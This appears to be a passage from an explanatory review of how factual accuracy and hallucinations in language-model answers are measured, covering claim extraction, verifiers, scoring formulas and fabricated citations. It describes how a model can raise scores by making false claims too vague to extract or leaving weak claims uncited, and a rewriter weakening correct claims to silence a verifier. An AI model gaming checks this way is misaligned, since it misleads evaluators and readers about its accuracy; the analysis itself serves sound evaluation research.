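The extraction program Claimify is designed to avoid guessing at a sentence's meaning. It first selects the verifiable parts of a sentence, then looks for ambiguities, and splits the sentence into claims only if readers would probably agree on what it means. Otherwise, it discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts. A wrong date could therefore go unchecked because the same sentence contains an unclear "they".

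Some explanations are lost for similar reasons. *Verifying the Verifiers* lists as unverifiable a sentence that begins "This is due to exercise strengthening the heart muscle". The sentence alone doesn't make clear what "this" refers to, so an extractor may skip it, even though the physiology can be checked in a textbook.

Longer claims can keep more of the links. VERIFY, which extracts roughly half as many claims as VeriFact, missed only 0.51 relations per answer. But a long claim fails if any part of it is wrong. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about France's population in 2026, excluding its overseas departments. VeriScore treats this sentence as one claim, so a wrong year counts the same as a wrong population.

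TriQua stores the core statement separately from its qualifiers, which can express a time, a place, a condition or a cause. The France sentence counts as three units, so if only the year is wrong, the other two are still correct. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, TriQua's scores differed from those of human annotators by an average of 8.2 percentage points, a small improvement on VeriScore's 9.0. Biographies contain few causes, so they are a weak test of whether the method preserves them. A qualifier can modify only the core statement, not another qualifier, so TriQua probably suits a single condition better than a chain of reasoning.

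All of these methods miss what a reply implies without stating. In the Ardenby reply, the sentence about why takings rose comes soon after the mention of the study by Hartley and Osei, and many readers would assume that the study had established the reason. The reply never states this, so there is no claim to extract. The methods also miss advice. If the reply had ended by urging other towns to close their high streets, VeriScore would not have extracted the recommendation, however poor the reasons for it.

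### Checking only names, dates and citations

Some detectors check only entities, such as names, places, dates and citations, instead of claims. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector meant to flag fabrications while a model is still writing. The detector is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it produces each token, to estimate whether the token belongs to an invented entity.

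Obeso and colleagues chose to check entities for practical reasons. An entity begins and ends at particular tokens, so the detector can flag it as soon as it appears. A claim may not be complete until the end of the sentence, and rewriting it breaks the connection with the original words. Claims also take a lot of work to check, because one sentence can produce dozens of them, each requiring several searches. Obeso and colleagues argue that checking entities instead misses few errors, since false claims typically contain an invented or misused entity.

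To train the detector, Obeso and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for the entities in thousands of answers and label each one. In a test with planted errors, Claude found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. Despite these labeling errors, the detector worked much better than earlier methods that rely on the model's uncertainty. On long answers from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, it scored a randomly chosen invented entity higher than a genuine one about 90% of the time, compared with 71% for a method that measures how much the meaning varies between repeated answers. At a threshold that wrongly flagged a tenth of the genuine entities, the detector caught about 70% of the invented ones.

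Its main limitation is that real entities can appear in false statements. If a model attributed "Footfall after Closure" to Ruth Calder, the mayor and the study would both be real and only the attribution would be wrong. The false explanation in the Ardenby reply contains no name, date or citation. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and their labelling sometimes covered whole phrases when no single entity was wrong.

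Some evidence suggests that the detector responds to more than invented names. It distinguished right from wrong solutions to mathematics problems, which contain few entities, about as well as it detected invented entities in long answers. It may be picking up a more general sign that the model is making a mistake. It is not yet known whether that sign appears when a model gives a plausible but false cause, because the training labels seldom cover such errors.

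### Precision, recall and the effect of vagueness

Once a verifier has judged the claims, most tests calculate factual precision. If an answer contains *T* extracted claims and the verifier finds *S* of them supported, precision is

*P* = *S* / *T*

Precision alone favours short answers, since a model that makes one safe statement scores 100%. SAFE therefore introduced a second measure, recall, which depends on a target number of supported claims, *K*:

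*R* = min(1, *S* / *K*)

The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, the same kind of average as SimpleQA's F-score:

*F*1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If no claim is supported, the score is zero. VeriScore uses the same formulas and sets *K* to the median number of claims it extracts from all the tested models' answers in a given domain. In its original tests, *K* ranged from 11 for everyday chatbot conversations to 32 for LongFact. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also uses the formulas as its main measure of long-answer accuracy.

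Recall has a large effect on the results. Two versions of GPT-3.5 averaged 56.0 and 43.5 on VeriScore, and Song and colleagues attribute the lower score to shorter answers, about nine sentences instead of sixteen. But recall in this sense measures only the number of supported claims, so filler can count towards *K*. Liu, Zhang and colleagues also object that the same target applies to simple and complicated questions. They instead compare each answer with a list of facts that a good answer should contain. *Beyond Precision* (2026) also weights such facts by importance.

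Suppose an answer contains 20 claims, the verifier supports 15, and *K* is also 20. Precision, recall and *F*1 are all 0.75. Now suppose the model rewrites the five false claims too vaguely for the extractor to pick up. For example, "Takings rose by 12%" might become "the effect on trade was striking". *T* falls to 15 and precision rises to 1. Recall stays at 0.75, and *F*1 rises to 0.86, although the answer contains no more true claims than before.

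| What happens to the five false claims | *T* | *S* | Precision | Recall | *F*1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They stay as they are | 20 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| The model deletes them | 15 | 15 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| They become too vague to extract | 15 | 15 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| They become vague but true, and the extractor keeps them | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The model corrects them | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

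When *S* is no larger than *K*, *F*1 equals 2*S* / (*T* + *K*), so removing an unsupported claim lowers *T* and raises the score. Correcting a false claim raises the score more, so a model that can give the right answer does better by giving it. A model that can't still gains by being vague, and it gets the same score as if it had honestly left the claim out.

The target *K* gives limited protection against vagueness, because VeriScore sets it from the answers of the models under test. If every model became vaguer, and answers went from 20 extracted claims to 15, *K* would fall to 15 and the vague answer in the example would score a perfect 1.

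A small change in wording can remove a claim. Under the criteria in *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), a statement about "the war" is unverifiable unless it is clear which war it means. The fourth row of the table is realistic too. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) tested several programs that make the claims in biographies less specific, and all of them raised the FActScore. Being less specific can help, since "born in the 1940s" is better than a wrong year, but it counts as much toward the score as the right year.

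One partial remedy is the score proposed in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026). It gives more credit to supported claims that are more specific, gives nothing for omitted claims and deducts points for unsupported ones. The exact year would then earn more than the decade. But a claim too vague to check would still score higher than a wrong one, so a model that doesn't know the answer would have the same reason to be vague.

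*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) deals with hedging, a common form of vagueness. When an answer says that something "may be" the case, the paper's extractor is supposed to record the underlying factual association if someone could trace it to documentation or a similar source. Adding "may" to a false statement therefore doesn't necessarily remove it from the count. The drawback is that a careful writer who says a drug may cause headaches could be judged as if they had said it does.

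### Is it fair to leave out what nobody can verify?

The usual defence of these exclusions is that a test should not mark opinions as errors, as earlier methods did. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported statements and found that five were subjective, including praise for the actor Chadwick Boseman that the system had copied from a journalist. SAFE has the same weakness. When Metropolitansky and Larson ran it on answers from Microsoft's Copilot, it extracted claims from more than 93% of the sentences in which human annotators had found no factual claim.

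The comparison by Claimify's developers also shows that a filter can remove a lot of verifiable information along with opinions. VeriScore's claims covered only 56.1% of the verifiable information in the Copilot answers, while SAFE's covered 87.4%. Claimify covered 87.6% and still kept out most of the unverifiable material, so the large loss is a fault of VeriScore's filter, not of filtering in general. Claimify's developers ran this test themselves, on one set of answers and with GPT-4o as the judge, but the gap is too wide for a modest bias to explain.

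A better filter would still need an agreed boundary between fact and opinion. For *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues asked pairs of annotators with degrees in the relevant fields which of 958 claims from scientific explanations were worth checking. The two annotators in a pair gave the same answer 77% of the time. After correction for chance, their agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and 0.17 in the arts and humanities.

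The defence is weakest for exaggeration. Overclaims overstate how widely or how certainly a finding holds, and Abu Ahmad and colleagues note that this overstatement usually excludes them from the set of claims worth checking. The last sentence of the Ardenby reply is an overclaim, because it generalises about town centres from a flawed study of one street. It is hard to treat that sentence as an opinion, since a reader could easily take it as the main finding.

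VeriScore can also treat vague claims more leniently than precise ones. When Song and colleagues gave annotators search results for 320 claims that VeriScore's extractor had accepted as verifiable, the annotators could not settle 42% of them. VeriScore counts such claims as unsupported, so an obscure but true date can lower a model's score, while a vague and misleading generalisation leaves it unchanged because the extractor skips it.

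A test can reasonably leave opinions out of its error count and still report how many statements it excluded. In the worked example, it could report 15 supported and five false claims before the rewrite, and 15 supported claims and five excluded statements after it. The second result would then no longer look like a simple improvement. Someone would still have to read a sample of the excluded statements to estimate how many were opinions and how many were false claims in vaguer words.

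## How claims are checked, and where checkers go wrong

After a long answer is split into claims, a verifier decides which are true. In most tests, the verifier is a program that writes a search query, collects evidence, compares it with the claim and labels the claim. A mistake at any stage can lead the program to label a true claim false or a false claim true.

### From query to label

A program checking the claim that Hartley and Osei found a 12% rise in takings on Mill Street might first search for "Ardenby Mill Street takings 12%", find nothing useful, and then try the study's title. In *FactBench*, Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automated this trial and error. FactBench is a set of 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, and its checking program is VERIFY, the one whose longer claims kept more of the links between facts. In VERIFY, a language model writes a query,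 reads what Google returns and writes a better query, for five rounds. The model then summarises the evidence, compares it with the claim and chooses a label.

The evidence at this stage consists of snippets, the line or two of text that a search engine shows under each link. VeriScore also relies on search results, ten for each claim. Snippets take little compute to process and are often enough to check a date or a job title, but they leave out context. A snippet from the Hartley and Osei study might contain the 12% figure without the sentence, several pages later, explaining that the sample excluded shops that had closed. Or it might contain only the title, leaving the verifier unable to check the figure even though it is in the paper. These omissions probably explain part of the document-reading verifier's lead over the snippet-based ones in the DeepFact experiments.

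A verifier with the full text still has to find the right passage. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested five automatic measures of factual accuracy on 11 datasets of summaries, answers based on retrieved documents, and other question answering. The measures disagreed with one another and often misjudged how accurate a whole system was. They were also biased against text that heavily paraphrased its source or drew on distant parts of it. Most readers would want a summary to combine a finding on page 2 with a caveat on page 30 and explain both in its own words. These measures are more likely to penalise such a summary than one that copies a single sentence.

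### Claims with no evidence either way

When a search finds nothing that supports or contradicts a claim, tests with only two labels usually give it the same label as a false claim, as VeriScore does. For example, if the only record of Ruth Calder's election as mayor of Ardenby is in a box at the town hall, a model that correctly names her as mayor gets the same score as one that names the wrong person.

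FactBench has a third label, "undecidable", for claims on which the evidence is missing, incomplete or ambiguous. Its hallucination score counts each of these as half an error:

*H* = (*U* + 0.5*D*) / √*V*

Here *U* is the number of unsupported claims, *D* the number of undecidable ones and *V* the total number of verifiable claims. If the Ardenby reply has 12 claims, with two unsupported and three undecidable, it scores 3.5/√12, or about 1.0. With only two labels, the same reply would have five unsupported claims and score about 1.4. The square root keeps many true claims from masking the errors in a long answer. With all three labels, doubling the number of claims of every kind would raise the score from about 1.0 to 1.4, whereas a plain percentage would not change.

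Fatahi Bayat and colleagues chose the weight of one half after examining examples by hand. It's a reasonable compromise, but nobody knows whether half of the undecidable claims are false, and the share surely varies by subject. The half weight affects only the hallucination score, which the researchers used to select prompts that often lead models into error. To compare models, they used ordinary factual precision, which counts an undecidable claim the same as a false one.

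This affects one of the benchmark's main findings, that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is no more accurate than the much smaller Llama 3.1 70B. On the hardest prompts, the larger model's precision was 68.6% and the smaller one's 70.1%. But the larger model made fewer unsupported claims and more undecidable ones, mainly because it used more subjective words such as "solid" and "well-known". Its lower precision seems to come mostly from this wording, not from more factual errors.

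When its search finds no evidence, Factcheck-GPT, an earlier checking program, instead relies on what its underlying language model learned in training. This is risky for claims about recent events, and a verifier trained on the same websites as the model under test may make the same errors. Factcheck-GPT's labels matched those of human annotators more often than VERIFY's did, although VERIFY's scores correlated more strongly with the annotators' scores across responses. The human labels can't show which way of handling missing evidence is better, because the annotators marked a claim "factual" if they found support for it and "other" otherwise, so they also grouped unsettled claims with false ones.

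The score depends heavily on which program checks the answer. On the hardest prompts, GPT-4o's precision was 57% with FActScore, 67% with SAFE, 76% with VERIFY and 87% with Factcheck-GPT. Part of this spread comes from how each program splits an answer into claims.

### An audit of VeriScore

VeriScore has become a common measure, so its own accuracy matters. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly about training, also audited VeriScore's verdicts. Two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims from answers by six versions of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They saw up to ten search results for each claim but not VeriScore's verdict, and could choose "supported", "not supported" or "cannot tell". To compare their labels with VeriScore's, they merged the last two, as VeriScore does.

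The two annotators gave the same label to 203 claims. Among these, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. The search results did support the other 35% of rejected claims. Amatya and colleagues conclude that VeriScore's precision scores are, if anything, too low.

The annotators judged only whether the search results supported each claim, so VeriScore can count as right when it accepts a popular myth that a website repeats or rejects a true claim that the search missed. The percentages also leave out every claim on which the annotators disagreed. These were more than a fifth of the claims both had labelled, and a program probably does worse on them. Both annotators thought that another 24 of the 300 items were not claims. VeriScore sometimes turns a list of songs into "claims" that consist only of titles, and then marks them as supported.

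Changing the source of evidence made an even bigger difference. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points for every version that wrote full-length answers. Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims that web results had supported. Two of the trained versions also moved ahead of the original model, one by a statistically significant margin, after scoring slightly below it with web evidence. Some of the drop may be due to how the program searched the articles, since it looked at passages of only 25 words and could easily have missed support spread over a paragraph.

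The same answers can also receive quite different scores for other reasons. The table shows how much four choices changed the scores of the original Llama 3.1 8B with its answers unchanged. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions.

| What the researchers changed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for biographies, from the web to Wikipedia | Precision | 35% | 14% |
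| Irrelevant claims in answers to general questions, from counted to removed | Precision | 62% | 49% |
| *K*, the target number of supported claims in a biography, from 5 to 29 | *F*1 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Judge of the TruthfulQA answers, from GPT-4o to gpt-oss-120b | Accuracy | 42% | 47% |

The drop in the second row is probably too large. A language model decided which claims were irrelevant, and the annotators agreed with only 55% of its decisions to remove a claim, compared with 99% of its decisions to keep one. The change of judge in the last row altered up to a third of the individual grades, depending on the version of the model, although its effect looks modest in the table.

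Claim extraction is also somewhat random. When VeriScore was run twice on the same responses, it extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of them. A gap of a point or two between models' scores could easily come from this variation, especially on a small set of prompts.

A precision score can depend on how replies with no extracted claims are counted. One of the trained versions usually replied with a single word, from which VeriScore extracted no claims. Its precision on general questions was 10% when those replies were counted as zero and 78% when they were left out.

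### Half of the flags were wrong

A false alarm does more damage when a program acts on it. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) studies a system that corrects medical answers after writing them. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease from memory. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, split the answers into claims and compared each general medical claim with five passages from the European Society of Cardiology (ESC) guidelines. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the claims GPT-4.1-mini had marked as refuted. The researchers tried four ways of retrieving the passages and ran each three times.

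On the first pass, the verifier refuted a claim 606 times, and the researchers reviewed every case:

| What the review found | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicted the guidelines | 284 | 47% |
| The claim was consistent with the guidelines, so the verifier was wrong | 235 | 39% |
| Another source showed the claim to be correct, and the guidelines did not directly contradict it | 50 | 8% |
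| The claim followed a different version of the guidelines | 37 | 6% |

Only the first row counts as true hallucinations. These made up 44.7% to 50.6% of flags across the four retrieval methods, so counting every flag as an error would give about twice as many hallucinations as the verifier actually found. Splitting the guidelines into smaller pieces helped the verifier catch more hallucinations but also caused more false alarms. Searching only the relevant section of the relevant guideline gave the best results.

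The share of true hallucinations may be somewhat too low. A doctor confirmed the suspected hallucinations, but the paper describes no such review of the supposed verifier errors. GPT-5.4, given the same passages, also refuted 113 of those 235 claims. Both models may have misread the passages in the same way, or some of the claims may really have been wrong. An outdated recommendation could also harm a patient, even if it matches an older guideline. Counting these version mismatches as errors would raise the share to 53%.

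The verifier missed errors too. The review identified 59 distinct hallucinations, and a single run caught between 35.6% and 41.2% of them. These rates overstate how many the verifier catches, because the 59 include only hallucinations that at least one run had flagged. To look for others, the doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing any verdicts and found five wrong.

After adjusting for how they chose the 100 claims, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of the accepted claims were wrong. The verifier accepted 14,274 claims, so this implies that it missed about 450 errors, compared with the 284 it caught. The estimate is imprecise, with a range from 95 to 963 missed errors. Still, the verifier may have reported too few errors overall, even though half of its flags were wrong.

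The program missed five errors, none of which was an invented fact or a dubious theory about causes. Two answers gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170, and another upgraded a recommendation to the strongest class. These errors are checkable, since anyone could have found them by comparing the answers with the right page of the guideline.

Some corrections made the answers worse. Of the 49 genuine errors that the researchers found among the flagged claims in the final answers, 17 came from a correction. In other cases, the rewriter weakened a claim until the verifier no longer flagged it. This happened to 11 of the 18 distinct claims that were correct according to another source, so the reader lost sound information while the system would log a successful correction. Still, the system removed most of the hallucinations it caught, and only 1.7% of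 the final answers contained a known genuine error.

Masimov and colleagues found two warning signs. Claims that the verifier refuted under all four retrieval methods were true hallucinations 56% of the time, compared with 26% for those it refuted under only one. When GPT-5.4 disputed a claim that the cheaper model had accepted, the doctor found an error in 3 of 11 cases, compared with 2 of the other 89. People can therefore use disagreement between verifiers to decide what to check first, even if agreement doesn't prove that a verdict is right.

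### When the reference answer is wrong

Researchers measure a verifier's accuracy against labelled claims, but the labels can be wrong too. *Verifying the Verifiers* collected 1,749 labelled examples from 14 benchmarks. The researchers re-examined 344 examples where at least one language model had disagreed with the label and given reasons that three AI judges rated as sound. They found that 117 labels (6.7% of the whole collection) were wrong and another 159 examples (9.1%) were ambiguous. There may be more among the other 1,405, which nobody re-examined.

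In one ambiguous example, a news story calls a football club "United" and the statement being checked calls it the "Red Devils". A football fan would accept the statement because they know this is a nickname for Manchester United, but an annotator who had never heard the nickname might not. Other cases depend on rounding, such as whether "1,000" matches 1,000.3 in the document.

Cleaning the data changed the verifiers' ranking. MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, dropped from second place to fifth. The number of examples labelled as supported rose from 872 to 897, even though the researchers had removed the ambiguous ones. Most of the wrong labels must therefore have marked supported statements as unsupported, the same mistake VeriScore often makes.

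Faulty reference answers become a bigger problem as models improve, because they account for a growing share of the remaining failures. Some errors, such as a wrong date, are easy to correct, but a wrong reason for the rise in takings on Mill Street would be much harder to discover. If an expert wrote the reference answer and a model disagreed, most graders would presumably side with the expert.

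### What counts as a hallucination

Even when the reference answer is correct, checkers may apply different rules to it. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) compares two. Under the *faithfulness* rule, an answer contains a hallucination if any part of it lacks support in the reference answer. Under the *correctness* rule, it contains one only if it contradicts the reference or includes a specific detail that is false. If the question asks for the capital of France and the reference is just "Paris", the answer "Paris, which lies on the Seine" breaks the faithfulness rule, because the reference does not mention the river, but satisfies the correctness rule. "Paris, founded in 1887" breaks both rules, because the date is false and does not appear in the reference.

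An annotator applied the correctness rule to 900 answers from three small models and found hallucinations in about 45% of them. Seven language models then labelled the same answers under each rule. GPT-5-mini labelled 44% as containing hallucinations under the correctness rule and 73% under the faithfulness rule.

The table compares several checkers on the 300 answers that Llama 3 8B wrote. The annotator had labelled 134 of them (45%) as hallucinations. ROUGE-L measures how many words an answer shares with the reference in the same order. An entailment model estimates whether one text implies another.

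| Checker | Good answers flagged | Hallucinations missed | Resulting hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | 155 | 1 | 96% |
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness rule | 110 | 1 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4, correctness rule | 20 | 13 | 47% |
| ROUGE-L | 25 | 68 | 30% |
| Llama 3 8B, correctness rule | 13 | 85 | 21% |

A developer could therefore report that the same model hallucinates in a fifth of its answers or in nearly all of them. The checking rule explains much of this spread, but not all. On another model's answers, GPT-5.4 applied the faithfulness rule so strictly that it flagged 99%, while Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 54% with the same instructions. Under the correctness rule, they flagged 59% and 52%.

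The prompt for the correctness rule also includes the instruction "Wrong-but-vague is NOT a hallucination." Such answers are classed as incorrect instead, unless they contradict the reference or include a specific false detail. The annotators followed the same policy. If a model were asked how much takings rose on Mill Street, a false answer of "by 40%" would count as a hallucination, but "the effect on trade was striking" might not, even if the real effect was small.

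This instruction probably accounts for little of the 29-point gap between GPT-5-mini's two rates. Most of the gap seems to come from true additions like the remark about the Seine. When Valjakka and colleagues removed such extra material from the answers, the share of good answers flagged under the faithfulness rule fell from 53% to 23%. They also tried a shorter prompt for the correctness rule, without the sentence about vagueness. GPT-5-mini gave 95.7% of the answers the same label, and its overall rate changed by less than half a point. But the shorter prompt still defined a hallucination as a contradiction or a false "specific verifiable detail", so it still exempted most vague answers. None of the experiments isolated the effect of exempting vague answers, which would require counting vague wrong answers as hallucinations while still allowing true additions.

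GPT-5-mini's close agreement with the annotator doesn't justify the exemption either, because the annotator applied it too. There is good reason to separate invented figures from vague phrases, since readers are more likely to rely on the figures. But a benchmark should then count vague wrong answers separately, just as it should count the statements an extractor leaves out.

The judges were also less reliable on longer answers. Under the correctness rule, the three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more, which were still only about a paragraph long.

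The direction of a checker's bias is hard to predict from its instructions. With the same prompt and the same answers, GPT-5.4 slightly overcounted hallucinations and Llama 3 8B missed most of them. Godbole and Jia therefore advise anyone who uses an automatic measure to validate it by hand in their own field. The sample needs to include claims the checker accepted as well as those it rejected. Reviewing only the flagged claims would have shown that half of the cardiology alarms were false, but would have missed the wrong heart-rate threshold.

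## Fabricated citations and real citations that do not support the claim

The citation is the easiest part of the Ardenby reply to mark right or wrong, because a catalogue search either finds the study or doesn't. A program can run that search millions of times. This is probably the main reason invented citations appear so often in studies of AI errors and in news stories about them.

A citation is a reference failure if its source does not exist or is misidentified, and a content-grounding failure if its source, real or not, does not support the claim. A catalogue search can expose a reference failure, but if the source is real, someone has to read it to find out whether it supports the claim.

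### Counting invented references in scientific papers

The largest count so far, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from January 2020 to August 2025. The papers are preprints (papers posted before peer review) from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and a 10% sample of journal articles from PubMed Central.

The matching program compared only titles. It found 95.1% of them in an index built from two large databases of academic work, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. Many of the rest were non-academic works, such as news articles, or titles that the program had misread. After a language model removed the entries that were probably not academic works, 2.33% remained unmatched. A second attempt at reading the titles reduced this to 1.54%. Finally, the researchers searched Google Scholar and accepted a reference if it had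 a clear record of its own or if several papers had cited a work with the same title.

Some real references fail all of these steps, such as an obscure book that no database lists, so Zhao and colleagues don't call any single unmatched reference fabricated. The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The researchers treat that earlier share as the normal rate of mistakes by authors and by their own program, and count only the excess as hallucinated.

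| Collection | Excess share of references, August 2025 | Estimated hallucinated references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (physics, mathematics, computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social science, law, humanities) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (journal articles) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025 if the trend continued to the end of the year. That figure is less exact than it looks because the count for a third of the year is projected.

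The method also assumes that the normal error rate would have stayed constant without language models. It might have risen anyway, because new papers cite new work and databases can be slow to list it. But the excess is larger in papers whose wording shows stronger signs of AI writing, and slow databases would not easily explain that difference.

Other features of the method lower the estimate. It would normally miss a real title with the wrong authors. It would normally also miss an invented title that enough papers have already repeated, because Google Scholar then shows it as a cited work. The share of references that appear in Google Scholar only because other papers cite them, and that lead to no real publication, has risen steeply since 2024. Invented references are easy to detect only while the catalogues are free of them, so each one that gets published makes later searches slightly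 less reliable.

Fabricated citations are spread thinly across many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. The typical case seems to be an otherwise ordinary paper whose authors accepted a few of a model's suggested references without looking them up.

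Existing checks remove few fabricated citations. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected and found a much higher rate of hallucinated references, 2.2% by August 2025, but an estimated 78.8% of the non-existent citations still got past moderation. They also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, and 85.3% of the hallucinated citations were still there. Searching for a reference takes seconds, but auditing reference lists is not part of arXiv moderation, and most peer reviewers presumably don't do it either. The survival of these citations therefore doesn't mean that experts examined and approved them.

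Zhao and colleagues call invented titles "the most detectable form of the problem" and say that real sources cited for claims they do not support are more common and harder to find. Their data cannot confirm that these citations are more common, because the program never opened a cited paper.

### Does a test that demands citations create the error it counts?

Authors delete some of the false references that models give them, so published papers understate how many the models produce. For *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models directly for papers on about a hundred topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. All ten were small or mid-sized models and answered without web search. A program compared their 69,557 citations with three databases and scored each match from 0 to 100, with the title worth 60 points, the authors 20 and the year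 20. Citations that scored below 80 counted as hallucinated. By that rule, hallucination rates ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Most of these rates are probably far too high. Of the citations that failed, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79, and when another model searched the web for 75 citations in that band, it found that 71 were genuine. If the whole band counts as real, the overall rate drops from 41.7% to 17.4%, and Haiku's drops from 56.8% to 22.8%. A further 31% of the failures looked like garbled versions of real titles. Only 6.0% resembled no known work, which is about 2.5% of all the citations. Even checking whether a source exists requires someone to set a threshold, because a citation can get anything from one word to every word wrong.

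Naser also ran a control in which the same models explained the same topics, and none of the 3,030 responses contained a formal citation. Naser concludes that models fabricate citations because they are asked for them, not because of an intrinsic tendency. The control can't show this, because both its instructions and the question itself prohibited the models from citing papers, authors or references. The main prompt required at least eight papers, and the models followed the instructions in both cases. This experiment doesn't show what they do when a user asks a question without mentioning sources.

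Requiring a set number of citations can push a model to fabricate some of them. A model that can recall only five good papers on a topic but has to list eight must either list fewer or make up three. Naser's prompt made this conflict worse by also telling models to cite only papers they were confident existed. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano had the two lowest rates on the strict rule, and they also gave at most about half as many citations as the other models. Naser suggests that their training may have taught them to cite only when confident.

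Citations also failed the strict rule more often when the prompt asked for recent advances (74.1%) than when it asked for the most influential papers (55.0%). Both figures are above the overall rate, presumably because the total includes prompts in which the models chose from a supplied list. By contrast, *New sources of inaccuracy* mentions a study by Volk and colleagues in which only 0.6% of ChatGPT's references were invented, on topics where scientists broadly agree. A single "citation hallucination rate" for a model is therefore hard to interpret without the prompt that produced it.

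But many real users ask for citations, and legal briefs need them. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested eight generations of ChatGPT models on 92 requests for legal documents like those that had got people into trouble in court. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if the name and reference number belonged to different cases. The rate fell from around 25% for the GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the GPT-4o models of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Newer models also put more citations in each document and cited less famous cases, so lawyers had more citations to check and each took longer.

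Naser counted the citations in the 3,030 control responses but did not check whether the explanations were true, so it is less clear how leaving out citations affects the accuracy of the claims. A model that omits its sources may give the same false account of why a bridge failed, and the reader then has less information to check it with. Requiring a citation adds one more thing that can be false, but it also gives the checker a place to start. A better experiment would ask a model the same questions with citations required, optional and forbidden, and check the underlying claims each time.

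### Opening the source

In February 2026, Fan, Delsad and colleagues introduced HalluHard, a benchmark that uses the citations in a model's answers to decide where to look when checking them. It has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation contains three answers. Every question outside programming comes with an instruction to support factual claims with citations in the text.

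An extraction program then picks out only claims that have a citation and describe the source's contents. It skips bare references, uncited statements and expressions of doubt. An uncited false explanation is therefore not counted, and a model would improve its score by leaving its weakest claims uncited, against the prompt's instructions.

The judge is GPT-5-mini with a search tool. Unlike SAFE, which reads only search snippets, it can open web pages and PDFs. It checks whether the source exists as cited and whether it fully supports the claim, and a claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. One failed claim stated that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge. The model had cited the right paper, so a catalogue search would not have caught the error, but SimpleQA's rules require answers that do not change.

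Fan and colleagues report the two kinds of failure separately for research questions, with and without web search. If the judge can't verify a source, it normally fails the content too, so the two columns overlap. The last column is the total hallucination rate minus the reference failure rate, which removes the overlap.

| Model | Reference failures | Content-grounding failures | Content failures per reference failure | Source real, claim unsupported |
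|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 2.6 | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 8.1 | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 2.2 | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 4.2 | 22.6% |

Search reduced both kinds of failure in both models, but it reduced reference failures more. In GPT-5.2-thinking, reference failures fell by 77% and content-grounding failures by 30%. In Opus 4.5, they fell by 82% and 65%. As a result, content-grounding failures, which are harder to check, went from about two and a half times as common as reference failures to eight times as common in GPT-5.2-thinking, and from about twice as common to four times as common in Opus 4.5.

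Checking only whether sources exist would have caught 37% of GPT-5.2-thinking's faulty claims when the model had no search, and 12% when it did. For Opus, the share fell from 46% to 24%.

With search, the share of claims that their source didn't support fell from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 74% to 24% for Opus, counting only claims whose source was real. But in every hundred cited claims from GPT, the number with a real source that didn't support them barely changed, from about 47 to about 46. Search mainly helped GPT users by reducing fabricated citations.

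Part of the difference between the models may come from the sources they cited. Opus cited more encyclopaedic sources, while GPT cited more research papers, many of them in PDFs that the models could not open from their search results. A source is harder to summarise correctly without reading it. Search helped less on other subjects. On legal questions, GPT-5.2-thinking's total hallucination rate was 33.5% without search and 35.6% with it.

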